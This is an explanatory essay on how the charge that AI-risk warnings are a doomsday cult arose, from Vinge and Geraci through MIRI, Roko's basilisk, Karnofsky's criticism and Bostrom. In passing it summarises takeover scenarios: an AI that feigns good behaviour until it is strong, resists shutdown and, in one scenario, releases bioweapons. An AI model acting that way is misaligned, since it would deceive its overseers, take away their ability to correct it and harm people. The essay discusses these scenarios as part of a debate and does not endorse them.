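# The charge that AI risk is a doomsday cult: how it arose and how advocates have answered it

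## What it means to call a warning about AI a doomsday cult

In late November 2026, the journalist Matthew d'Ancona (2026) criticized Anthropic in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*. The company builds some of the world's most capable AI systems and also warns that such systems could kill everyone. *The New World*, the British magazine that ran the article, summarized his complaint as being that Anthropic made "pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse" while its trillion-dollar flotation and the breakneck pace of the technology were bringing one closer.

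People who warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity have been compared to apocalyptic sects for about as long as they have had online communities. The comparison now comes from both the political left and right, and the people who make it mean different things by it.

The warning is that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and nobody has a reliable way to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend or stop when they tell it to. A system with a different goal would be more likely to achieve it if no one could switch it off, and a system much better than people at planning and persuasion might be able to prevent them from doing so. Humanity would then die out or permanently lose control of its future. Existential risk is the usual term for the danger of either outcome.

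Most people who hold this view attach odds to it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave "maybe 20%" as the chance that misaligned AI would stop ordinary life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) complained that Hubinger's remark sounded like a fun piece of trivia and that Shlegeris's was full of dry qualifiers. He found a clearer message on a poster from the protest group Stop AI, which read "AI WILL KILL US ALL" and gave no odds.

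The best-known story of how AI might cause human extinction is "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 and that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI makes the world rich and stable, waits, and in mid-2030 releases biological weapons in major cities. The psychologist Steven Pinker opens his long sceptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with that passage. He adds that Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction have ranged from one in five to one in three.

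These statements come from overlapping communities rather than a single organisation. The oldest is the rationalist community, which grew up around the website LessWrong and related blogs and worked out many of the arguments there. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill asked people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities that did most good per dollar. Its early causes included malaria and farm animals. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains that AI became a cause largely through "longtermists", members who give great weight to protecting future generations. Funding followed, including a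 reported $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 from the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Many effective altruists now work on safety at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Writers disagree about how far that makes an AI company part of the movement. Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and counts its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the very first effective altruists. Scribner reports that Amodei has not identified as one, though *Time* found deep ties to effective altruism among the company's early staff and funders.

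Some of the most prominent people warning about AI came from neither circle. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made today's AI possible, began to speak publicly about the danger in 2023. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts that year gave a median estimate of 5%, and a mean of 14.4%, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, within a century. Protest groups are different again. Stop AI, for example, wants AI companies to give up work that many effective altruists have joined those companies to do.

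### Cults, new religions and apocalypses

"Cult" was once a neutral word. The Latin *cultus* meant the veneration of a particular figure, and historians of the ancient world still use "cult" that way. Sarah Harvey, in *Abuse in New Religious Movements*, links the hostile sense to Protestant writers of the mid-nineteenth century, who attacked Mormons, Spiritualists and others as dangerous heretics. Sociologists later tried to preserve a technical meaning. In one scheme, from 1946, a sect splits off from an existing church, while a cult breaks with the norms and traditions of the whole society. But the hostile sense prevailed in popular usage. When young Westerners began joining groups such as the Unification Church in the 1960s and 1970s, families, churches and newspapers used "cult" as a word of alarm. The most famous case came in 1978, when more than 900 of Jim Jones's followers died by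 murder or suicide in Guyana.

Many sociologists of religion now avoid the word "cult". Eileen Barker (2014), in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, says that anyone who wants to find out whether a group abuses children or swindles its members has to define the group without reference to those things, because otherwise the definition has already answered the question. Barker founded Inform, a British charity that answers enquiries about minority religions, and Inform's *When is a Group a Cult?* applies this rule. Its staff would rather report that a founder has a murder conviction than call the group an evil cult. Erraticus' *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* (2018) says more bluntly that people reserve the word for religions they disapprove of. Harvey adds that the label has sometimes helped governments justify excessive force, as in the 1993 siege at Waco, Texas.

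The term that replaced "cult" is "new religious movement", which Barker defines as a religious movement whose members are mostly converts. Several traits tend to follow. Converts are keener than people born into a faith, and they often come from an unrepresentative part of society, which in the 1970s meant the young, white, well-educated middle class. A founder may hold personal authority over much of their lives and answer to nobody, and members may divide the world sharply into us and them. Effective altruism resembles such movements, at least in its demographics. A 2024 survey that Forlini cites found its members to be 75% white, highly educated and 32 years old on average. But a new political party or a young software company would match on the same points, and Barker warns that no activity is typical of new religions and untypical of old ones.

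A rival school, cultic studies, keeps the word "cult" *because* it is negative. Its scholars want a label for manipulation and coercion wherever these occur, and some would apply it to street gangs and terrorist organisations as readily as to religions. This is the version that bears most directly on AI, since a critic who uses it need not show that rationalists or effective altruists have a religion. Most of its checklists descend from the psychiatrist Robert Lifton's 1961 work on "thought reform" among American prisoners of war in Korea. They typically include:

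- a leader whom members may not criticise
- control over members' time, money and daily habits
- separation from family and friends
- punishment or shaming of doubt

Popular versions of the list often include a date for the end of the world, though that belongs to a different idea. Many coercive groups expect no apocalypse, and some groups that do expect one refuse to name a day. Barker notes that Jehovah's Witnesses have made no specific prediction since 1975.

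*Apocalypticism* (2021), an entry from the Centre for the Critical Study of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements (CenSAMM), offers a working definition of apocalyptic movements. It covers belief in the "impending or possible destruction of the world", in a physical global catastrophe, or in the radical transformation of society. Most of the entry concerns religious cases, but it includes secular ones, especially where they carry over religious themes. In an older and narrower sense, from the Greek *apokalypsis* (revelation), an apocalypse is something that a divine or supernatural source has disclosed.

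AI risk meets the wide definition. So do the Cold War fear of nuclear war and much current reporting on climate change, in which CenSAMM sees some of the same intention to reveal and instruct. AI risk does not meet the narrow definition, because the people who warn of it offer arguments and forecasts and do not appeal to a revelation. Whether AI risk is "apocalyptic" therefore depends mostly on which definition a critic has in mind, and the wide one includes dangers that nearly everyone accepts as real.

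Millenarianism, the hopeful counterpart to belief in doomsday, is the expectation of a collective salvation. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) follows the scholar Catherine Wessinger in including secular forms, such as movements that await rescue by extraterrestrials. People who expect AI to end disease and poverty within a few years are closer to millenarians than to believers in doomsday. Some people in the AI companies hold both expectations.

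### Four different charges

Critics who say "doomsday cult" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the others.

The *belief charge* is that the idea of AI risk has the content of a religious apocalypse and deserves doubt for that reason. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026) asks why society is betting its economy and democracy on "cult-like beliefs". She directs much of this at people who are selling AI, and says investors in SpaceX are buying into the imminent arrival of omniscient and omnipotent machines. Likeness to scripture is weak evidence here, for the reason just given about nuclear war. Better evidence would show that believers took the idea from religion without independent argument, or that they hold on to it whatever happens in AI research. Such evidence would explain the idea's appeal and give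 outsiders reason to examine the reasoning closely, but it would not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

The *group charge* is about how the people giving the warnings behave. Torres calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult", and other critics say the same of the rationalists. Assessing the charge requires evidence of conduct, such as what happens to members who dissent, who controls their housing and income, and what court records and former members report. Former members' accounts need careful handling. Harvey describes how sociologists long discounted them because the people who speak out are the ones with bad experiences, and how younger scholars now think their elders discounted them too much. Barker advises distinguishing between the movement, its leaders and its ordinary members, since observers regularly attribute the traits of one to another. This matters for AI because people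 can end up blaming a small breakaway group's crime on everyone who shares its worry. If the group charge is true, members are being harmed, which is serious whatever one thinks about AI. It also affects how far to trust what the group says, but not how far to trust Hinton, who was never a member.

The *prediction charge* is that prophets of doom have always been wrong. To support it, a critic would need dated forecasts, made by the people now warning about AI or by others using the same methods, and would have to check them against what happened, counting the successes as well as the failures. The world's survival so far proves little, because any population able to check will find that it has survived. Failed forecasts of lesser disasters are stronger evidence, because people would have been around to see those come true. A bad enough record would justify ignoring the next predicted date,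 but it would be weaker evidence about the danger itself, since a forecaster can be right about a danger and wrong about its timing.

Pinker's treatment of "AI 2027" shows why the exact prediction matters. Writing in late November 2026, he points out that the year in the title is about six weeks away, but he also reports that the forecasters called it their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In the scenario, AI overtakes human researchers in 2027 but does not kill people until 2030.

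Finally, the *motive charge* is that the warnings are marketing, a bid for power or an organised campaign. On the left, Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball calls extinction by AI a story the industry itself has imposed. On the right, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for regulation, and Trump has said "the whole thing is a hoax".

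Private messages in which warners admit that they do not believe their own warnings would be strong evidence for the motive charge. Payments and shared scripts would be weaker evidence, because sincere campaigns have budgets too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) accepts that well-funded groups promote the message about AI risk and that they deserve scepticism, but he argues that industry insiders and political groups with interests of their own are spreading the accusation. If the motive charge held for a given speaker, that speaker's alarm would be worthless as evidence, but the danger itself would be no more or less likely. These points apply only partly to Lennard's version of the charge, because a sincere warning can still distract people.

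The charge that people who warn about AI belong to a cult is hard to reconcile with the charge that their warnings are a marketing stunt, because the first implies that they believe the warnings and the second implies that they don't. Each charge could be true of different people, such as a sincere research team and a cynical sales department, but a critic who makes both against the same person needs to explain how both can be true.

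### Where a belief comes from, and whose word to take

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. Some Cold War writers described nuclear war in the language of the Book of Revelation, but the warheads were real. Likewise, even if every argument for AI risk had first appeared on one odd website among people who longed for a saviour, the arguments would still have to be judged on their merits.

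The best argument for the cult comparison is that most people cannot check the case for AI risk themselves and have to trust those who make it. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Ian Duncan (2026) recounts the rationalist community's history of "salvation stories" and "abusive experiments", and says it matters now because the community's alumni "are asking for public trust on AI". When Hubinger says "more than 10%", he is reporting a personal judgement, and a listener who moves towards his number is taking his word for it. It is then reasonable to ask what sort of people he learned from and how they treat someone who disagrees. A group that drives out doubters loses the members most likely to find the flaw in an argument, so agreement among those who remain is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Their agreement is weaker evidence still if they all learned the argument in the same place,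 because their judgements are not independent.

A listener who learns that a warning is unreliable should return to the estimate she held before hearing it, not a lower one. Suppose, using invented figures, that she starts out thinking there is a 2% chance of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 49. She then hears a warning from someone who would be five times as likely to give it if the danger were real as if it were not. Her odds become 5 to 49, or about 9%. If she then learns that this person's circle would have produced the same warning whatever the facts, the multiplier drops from five to one and her estimate returns to 2%. It would fall below 2% only if the circle were *more* likely to give the warning when the danger was not real.

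The discount also applies only to claims that rest on the witness's word. If a hostile laboratory can rerun an experiment, the result does not depend on the character of whoever ran it first, and anyone with the patience and background can follow a written argument. The testimony reply is therefore strongest against probabilities stated without supporting arguments and forecasts based on inside knowledge, which are what most of the public hears.

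### "Doomer" and "p(doom)"

"Doomer" already meant despair before critics used it in arguments about AI. By 2008 people were using it in internet forums about peak oil, the point at which oil production would begin to fall. Many on the forums believed the decline would make society collapse, and some cheerfully called themselves doomers and traded advice on surviving it. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon of a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying". The word spread through arguments about climate change the following year, after the novelist Jonathan Franzen suggested in *The New Yorker* that people stop pretending they could avert catastrophe.

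People who warn about AI dislike the label "doomer" mainly because, in the 4chan sense, it means someone who has given up, while someone who campaigns for a law or works on alignment evidently thinks that disaster is avoidable. The label also lumps together very different estimates. In a post explaining why he was less of a doomer than some others, Scott Alexander put the odds of extinction at about one in three. A minority have adopted the word anyway, including Liron Shapira, who hosts the programme *Doom Debates*.

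The term "P(doom)", read as "the probability of doom", came from within the AI risk community. It probably first appeared in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong by the programmer Tim Tyler, and for years it served as shorthand and something of a dark joke. It reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began to speak out. Public figures are now asked for their own estimates. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has said less than 0.01%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says more than 95%. Hinton has said above 50% on his own reading of the problem, and 10 to 20% once he allows for the opinions of others.

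These figures are hard to compare because people mean different things by doom, have different periods in mind, and may or may not be assuming that someone builds superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, has given very different figures for different outcomes. In 2023 he put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, which newspapers reported as a 50% chance of doom. He put the chance that building such AI would cause human extinction at about 20%.

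Some critics have concluded that outsiders learn little about risk from a p(doom), and that stating one is mainly a way to signal membership of the group that takes the question seriously. Lifton's list of eight features includes "loading the language", the use of a private vocabulary that closes off thought. But most trades have their own shorthand, and p(doom) at least invites disagreement, because people usually compare their estimates.

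## 2000 to 2022: a small internet community meets the comparison with religion

Critics first compared talk of superintelligence to religion because of what people hoped it would bring. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. The name "Singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function goes to infinity and stops giving usable values. Vinge was uneasy about the prospect, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made it famous, was delighted by it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts his two main forecasts, that AI would be able to do everything a human can by 2029 and that merging with machines would increase human intelligence a billionfold by 2045. In 2010 Kurzweil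 scored his own past predictions as 86% accurate, though some independent estimates were much lower.

A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls the idea "the Rapture for nerds", according to the SF Encyclopedia. Some Protestants believe that in the Rapture, Christ will lift the faithful off the earth before the world's final troubles. The joke caught on as "the rapture of the nerds". it.gen.nz's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2009), an explainer for general readers, took MacLeod to be mocking the breathless enthusiasm for "uploading", or copying a person's mind into a computer so that it can live on there. In an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, the novelist Cory Doctorow said he still could not tell whether the Singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief system. Such comparisons exasperated believers. Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the “Geek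 Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, called the Singularity "the opposite of religion", because it rests on confidence in human skill rather than on supernatural powers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky came from this world. In 2000, at twenty, he and two backers founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. At first Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and assumed that a mind so intelligent would work out for itself what was right. Within a few years he had decided that this was a mistake, and that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone unless its makers had given it the right goals. The institute still planned to build a superintelligence, but now it aimed to build a safe one, a "Friendly AI", before anyone else built an unsafe one.

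This plan resembled a religion more closely than most later warnings about AI do. Its two possible outcomes were extinction and a benevolent power that could end disease and protect humanity from every other danger. A tiny group would be responsible for which one came about.

### Geraci's comparison

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, turned the joke into a scholarly argument. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about robots, and developed the case in a 2010 book with the same main title. His main modern sources were Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) had argued that people would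 soon upload themselves to keep up with their machines. His ancient sources were the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul and Jewish works such as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch.

The ancient texts divide the universe into opposed halves, heaven and earth or saints and sinners, and hold that believers suffer because evil currently has the upper hand. Geraci argues that Moravec and Kurzweil also divide it, but into mind and body, or software and hardware, and that they value the mind and think the body holds it back. The AI writers suffer because people learn slowly, forget quickly and then die. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, quotes Moravec's complaint that "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst thing about death.

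Both the old texts and the new ones then promise a rescue. In the old texts, God overthrows evil and founds a purified kingdom, where the saved live forever in glorified bodies. In the new ones, machine intelligence spreads through the cosmos, which Moravec calls a "Mind Fire" and Kurzweil describes as the universe waking up. Uploaded minds live forever as software, and a powerful enough computer could resurrect the dead by simulating them. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) adds a parallel in timing. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem, and the AI writers likewise expect a technological paradise on earth before biological life gives way. In both accounts the outcome is also settled in advance, by God's plan in one and by evolution and the exponential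 growth of computing in the other.

Geraci believes these parallels exist because a culture steeped in Christian ideas about the end of the world produced engineers who told the same story. He compares this with Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rites for the first industrial robots when factories installed them. Popular books there tended to treat robots as partners in ordinary life, and did not promise escape from the body. The comparison is suggestive, but two countries differ in many ways besides religion, and Geraci himself asks for far more data. He also concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading from studying ancient Christianity.

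He is also cautious about how much the idea influenced engineers' work. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of these books. But when he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, Moravec's old department, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

The parallel fails in several places. Not every AI writer on Geraci's list wants to upload their mind. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains. An uploaded mind is also an odd counterpart to a Christian soul, because most ancient apocalyptic believers hoped to replace their sinful bodies with better ones, whereas Moravec hoped eventually to do without a body.

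A larger difference from the warnings about AI is that Moravec and Kurzweil predicted a good future. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an extract from a later book, Geraci calls apocalyptic believers "fundamentally optimistic" because they expect a better world to follow this one. He calls Hollywood films in which the world simply ends "eschatological" (about the end of things) and only loosely apocalyptic. By the same standard, a prediction that AI will kill everyone and leave nothing of value behind is not apocalyptic. The comparison fits people who fear extinction only so far as they also hope for a Friendly AI, as the institute did in 2010. Even then the fit is loose, because the institute thought nothing was preordained. It expected disaster unless someone solved a hard technical problem in time.

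In *Engineering Prophecies*, a short essay from 2018, Geraci says that the likeness to religious prophecy makes the forecast less credible, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He then largely retreats from this argument, admitting that the measured progress in hardware and software cited by Kurzweil and Moravec is "more promising" than a vision in the night. He still objects that exponential growth cannot go on forever and that the leap from email software to godlike machines is larger than its champions admit. Those are good objections, but they don't depend on the comparison with religion. Geraci also remarks that Moravec's future looked little closer in 2018 than in the 1980s. That was soon outdated for machine intelligence, because OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 two years later, though it has held up better for uploading.

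Other scholars have taken the comparison further. In the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced, Beth Singler traced both hope and despair about AI to a common anxiety. Syed Mustafa Ali criticized Geraci for leaving out race and colonialism. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, still starts from Geraci's reading of Moravec and Kurzweil when describing the promises technologists make now.

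### Yudkowsky on cults

Yudkowsky had been hearing the word "cult" for years before Geraci's book came out, and in December 2007 he wrote two essays about it on the group blog *Overcoming Bias*. He spun LessWrong off from that blog in 2009, according to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*.

*Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* begins with a press report that Wikipedia's top administrators had a secret mailing list and had turned on their critics. Yudkowsky argues that ordinary human biases can explain such behaviour without any special wickedness. People favour their own group and are prone to the halo effect, the tendency to assume that something good in one respect is good in all of them. When people with these biases gather around a goal they admire, they slide towards uncritical agreement unless they keep working against it. He compares this to a house warming up in summer after the air conditioning is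 turned off. A worthy cause doesn't protect a group from this, even if the group calls its cause "rationality". He cites the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand, which became "semicultish" despite constantly praising reason.

Two of the processes he has in mind reinforce themselves. In a "happy death spiral", people who love an idea find each new claim made for it more plausible, and so love it more. In "evaporative cooling", a group suffers some embarrassment, its moderates leave, and the more extreme members remain, with fewer people to argue with them.

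*Cultish Countercultishness* discusses people who nervously ask, "This isn't a cult, is it?" Yudkowsky thinks the question is badly formed because cults and other groups are not separate kinds, as cats and dogs are, and most checklists of cult features would also fit some political parties. He says people should look at each feature separately. Depriving members of sleep or threatening to beat dissenters is reason enough for an outsider to stay away, whatever the group is called, while strange beliefs show only that a group is strange. He suspects that people ask the question mainly because they fear standing apart from their friends, and he says real cults use the same fear to keep members.

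This is a sensible account of how groups go wrong, and it is similar to Barker's view of new religions. Yudkowsky sees its obvious weakness as a defence. He says an "Evil Guru" would also have a plausible and elaborate argument that his group was not a cult. He advises readers to examine the group's reasoning and decide for themselves.

Sleep deprivation and beatings have witnesses, but it is much harder for an outsider to see whether a group's members really consider objections or only pretend to, and a member who has stopped considering them is badly placed to notice. One commenter under the first essay asked how to tell the sound of a working "cult cooler" from a recording of one, and suggested inventing a "cultometer". Another proposed that a group that claims to be rational has at least accepted a public standard that critics can hold it to. Someone replied that the group could redefine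 rationality to exclude the critics' methods.

In the essays' most practical suggestion, Yudkowsky asks whether scientific journals hide authors' names from reviewers, so that a weak paper isn't accepted because its author is famous. Anyone can check whether a journal follows this procedure, but he proposes nothing comparable for his own circle. In 2009, in *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?*, he admitted that he could not see into his readers' minds to tell whether they agreed because he was making sense or because he had "creepy mind-control powers".

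Later observers have disagreed about this. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reports that several interviewees thought Yudkowsky's essays "create the raw material for a cult", but credits him for showing little interest in running one and for surrounding himself with people who disagree with him.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that wants to have come into existence as early as possible. It might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help to build it, because expecting punishment would have given them a reason to help. On this reasoning, merely reading the argument puts a person at risk, so readers named it after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills with its gaze.

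The argument has serious gaps. Once the machine exists, it gains nothing by carrying out the punishment. For the threat to work, people in the present would have to predict the machine's reasoning in detail, and the machine would have to know that they had. *Roko's Basilisk*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, argues that this kind of blackmail requires a large amount of shared information and trust between the parties, which does not seem to exist here.

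Yudkowsky berated Roko, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years. He later said he had behaved "very foolishly". He explained that he had been shocked that someone would publish an idea they believed was harmful, and that he did not want people looking for a version that worked. Other users protested openly, and some demanded that he restore the post.

The ban did more damage than the post could have done, because it drew attention to the topic and outside websites began to share the story. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that LessWrong's users could not discuss the argument on their own site, so they had little chance to say that hardly any of them believed it. Outsiders pieced together an account from rumours and fragments of old threads, and many naturally assumed that nobody would suppress an idea he thought was silly. The episode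 gave critics a strong illustration of the cult charge, since a leader had forbidden his followers to speak of a secret doctrine about a vengeful god that was apparently too dangerous for ordinary people to hear.

Critics still cite the episode. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* uses it against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025, and calls the basilisk a "belief" that comes from Yudkowsky's website. The deletion is fair evidence of poor judgement and heavy-handed moderation, but not that the community held the belief, and the case for AI risk does not rely on the basilisk.

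### Karnofsky's criticism of the institute

The institute's most searching critic in these years, Holden Karnofsky, shared its concern about AI. He had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and donors kept asking him about the institute. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but that he did not see the institute as a good place to give money. He planned to attend its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* covered the conference that year and asked whether futurists were leading everyone towards "nerdocalypse".

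In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his reasons at length on LessWrong. He first objected to the plan to build a Friendly AI. He put the chance of disaster on switching it on at more than 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof that it was safe. His reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. Cryptographers had decades of practice at proving systems secure, and their proofs still turned out to have flaws.

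Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". A tool works out an answer and displays it, as Google Maps does with the best route, and the user decides whether to follow it. An "agent" acts on its own conclusions. He expected very powerful AI to be available in tool form. He also argued that the institute's scenario required many separate things to be true. He was more than 90% confident that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming irrelevant, and he compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

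The second half of the post was about the organisation, and it came close to the outside check that Yudkowsky's essays lacked. Karnofsky asked what the institute had achieved that a stranger would find impressive. It had few strong endorsements, and the two famous supporters people mentioned to him, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, did not seem to share its specific views. Its staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational, but he saw no successful companies, prizes or clear innovations to back this up. He thought the belief was doing harm, because it let them blame disagreement on other people's inferior reasoning instead of re-examining their own arguments. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

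Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the institute's executive director, read a draft and said he generally agreed that the complaints were correct or, where they were wrong, that the institute had never clearly answered them. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that when he phoned the institute's advisers after taking the job, most told him nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation. One reader asked whether they were allowed to say such things on the public internet. The institute tightened its financial controls and won court judgments against the two former employees responsible for the theft.

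The institute conceded less on the technical points. Yudkowsky answered that calling a system a tool makes it sound safer but doesn't make the mathematics much easier to get right. A program that only gives advice can still recommend a complicated plan whose effects its users do not understand. The institute also expected somebody to build agents anyway because they are more useful, and AI companies later did.

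This is mixed evidence for the charge against the group. A closed sect would not give its most damaging critic a platform, and Karnofsky's post became one of the most upvoted on the site. But he was a respected ally with influence over donors, and critics like that are the easiest to welcome. His complaint about self-assurance also stood, since no one produced the evidence of superior rationality he had asked for. In 2016 he announced that he now took AI risk much more seriously, and Open Philanthropy, which he then led, became the field's largest funder.

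### The search for respectability

Academic philosophers had begun to engage by then. David Chalmers published an analysis of the Singularity in 2010. It drew a symposium of 26 contributions, and he answered the main ones in *The Singularity*. The institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013 and handed over the summit. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky planned to write up a set of open technical problems as quickly as he could, while colleagues organised workshops for mathematicians.

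*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, carried the argument to a wider public. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable machine might have almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. He added that nearly any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and stop people from changing its goal. A machine that recognized this would also have reason to behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. Much of this was familiar on LessWrong, but Bostrom brought a university post, an academic publisher and a cooler manner. Unlike most prophets, he warned readers in the preface that many of the book's points were "probably wrong". Elon Musk recommended the book within weeks.

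In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, held a conference in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter. Thousands of people later signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Musk and leading AI researchers. The letter called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls", but it did not mention extinction. Its mild wording made it easy to sign, so the signatures are weak evidence of what the signatories feared. Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

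MIRI published its own technical agenda at about the same time. The most influential agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came in 2016 from researchers mostly at Google and OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. It used the example of a cleaning robot, whose designer must stop it from knocking over a vase on its way across the room, or from covering up a mess so that it no longer sees one. According to the paper, accidents could be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence, so a graduate student could work on these problems without having any view about the end of the world.

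Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) gave individuals similar advice in a LessWrong post of November 2014, telling readers that they had a limited number of "weirdness points" and should spend them wisely. He argued that someone who urges his friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, arrange to be frozen after death and support open borders will probably persuade them of nothing. If he picks one of these and otherwise looks conventional, he may get a hearing. The social psychologist Edwin Hollander had similarly argued in 1958 that group members earn "idiosyncrasy credit" by conforming and contributing, and use it up when they deviate.

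The strategy achieved its aim. In January 2022 Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* that AI safety had grown from "the hobbyhorse of a few weird transhumanists" into a "medium-sized respectable field", with safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind and researchers at Stanford, Cambridge and Berkeley. But the strategy also had drawbacks. Holding back the belief that one's subject may kill everyone is a more serious omission than tactfully keeping quiet about one's stranger opinions on diet, and a journalist who later discovers it has grounds to suspect concealment. Introducing the field with examples about cleaning robots also leaves the public unprepared when its members start talking about extinction.

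### Two sceptics

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who ran the bookmarking site Pinboard, argued against concern about AI risk in a witty talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, in Zagreb in October 2016. He divided his objections into two kinds and illustrated them with people in robes who come to the door and say a UFO is about to visit Earth. The listener can take the "inside view" and debate the evidence for the UFO, or he can take the "outside view", notice the robes, the beads and the remote compound, and conclude that he is dealing with a cult even if he cannot refute what its members say.

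In his inside arguments, Cegłowski disputed the power that Bostrom attributed to intelligence. He said that Hawking, though vastly cleverer than a cat, could not have made one get into its carrier against its will, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus in 1932. He had once had a brilliant roommate who mostly lay around, which suggested to him that great intelligence need not bring great ambition. He doubted that a mind could redesign itself, since a brain surgeon cannot find the part of his own brain that makes him good at surgery. He also noted that recent successes in AI had come from feeding large amounts of data to fairly simple systems, with no sign of a program rewriting itself to become vastly more intelligent.

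These arguments have some force against the claim that intelligence quickly turns into unlimited power, but less against the milder claim that a machine much better than people at planning and persuasion would be dangerous. The emus won because they scattered and were hard to shoot, but humans have wiped out plenty of other birds, often without meaning to. The argument from existing AI was based on the systems of 2016, and anyone who wants to use it has to make it again for each new generation of systems.

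From the outside, Cegłowski thought the belief flattered programmers by making them the most important people in history. He called it religion for atheists, who could have the comforts of faith by imagining that they would build God instead of worshipping one. He also worried that people who expected an all-powerful machine might begin to act like one, scheming to control the future on everyone's behalf.

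The outside view is a reasonable way to save time, since nobody can investigate every group with an elaborate argument and most such groups are wrong. But the result depends on which comparison the listener chooses. The people worried about AI look absurd if the comparison is with flying-saucer sects, but they look like specialists with early knowledge of their subject if it is with the physicists who worried about atomic weapons before anyone had built one. By 2016 the people giving the warning included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Clothes and living arrangements cannot settle which comparison is right, so at some point the listener has to go back to the inside view.

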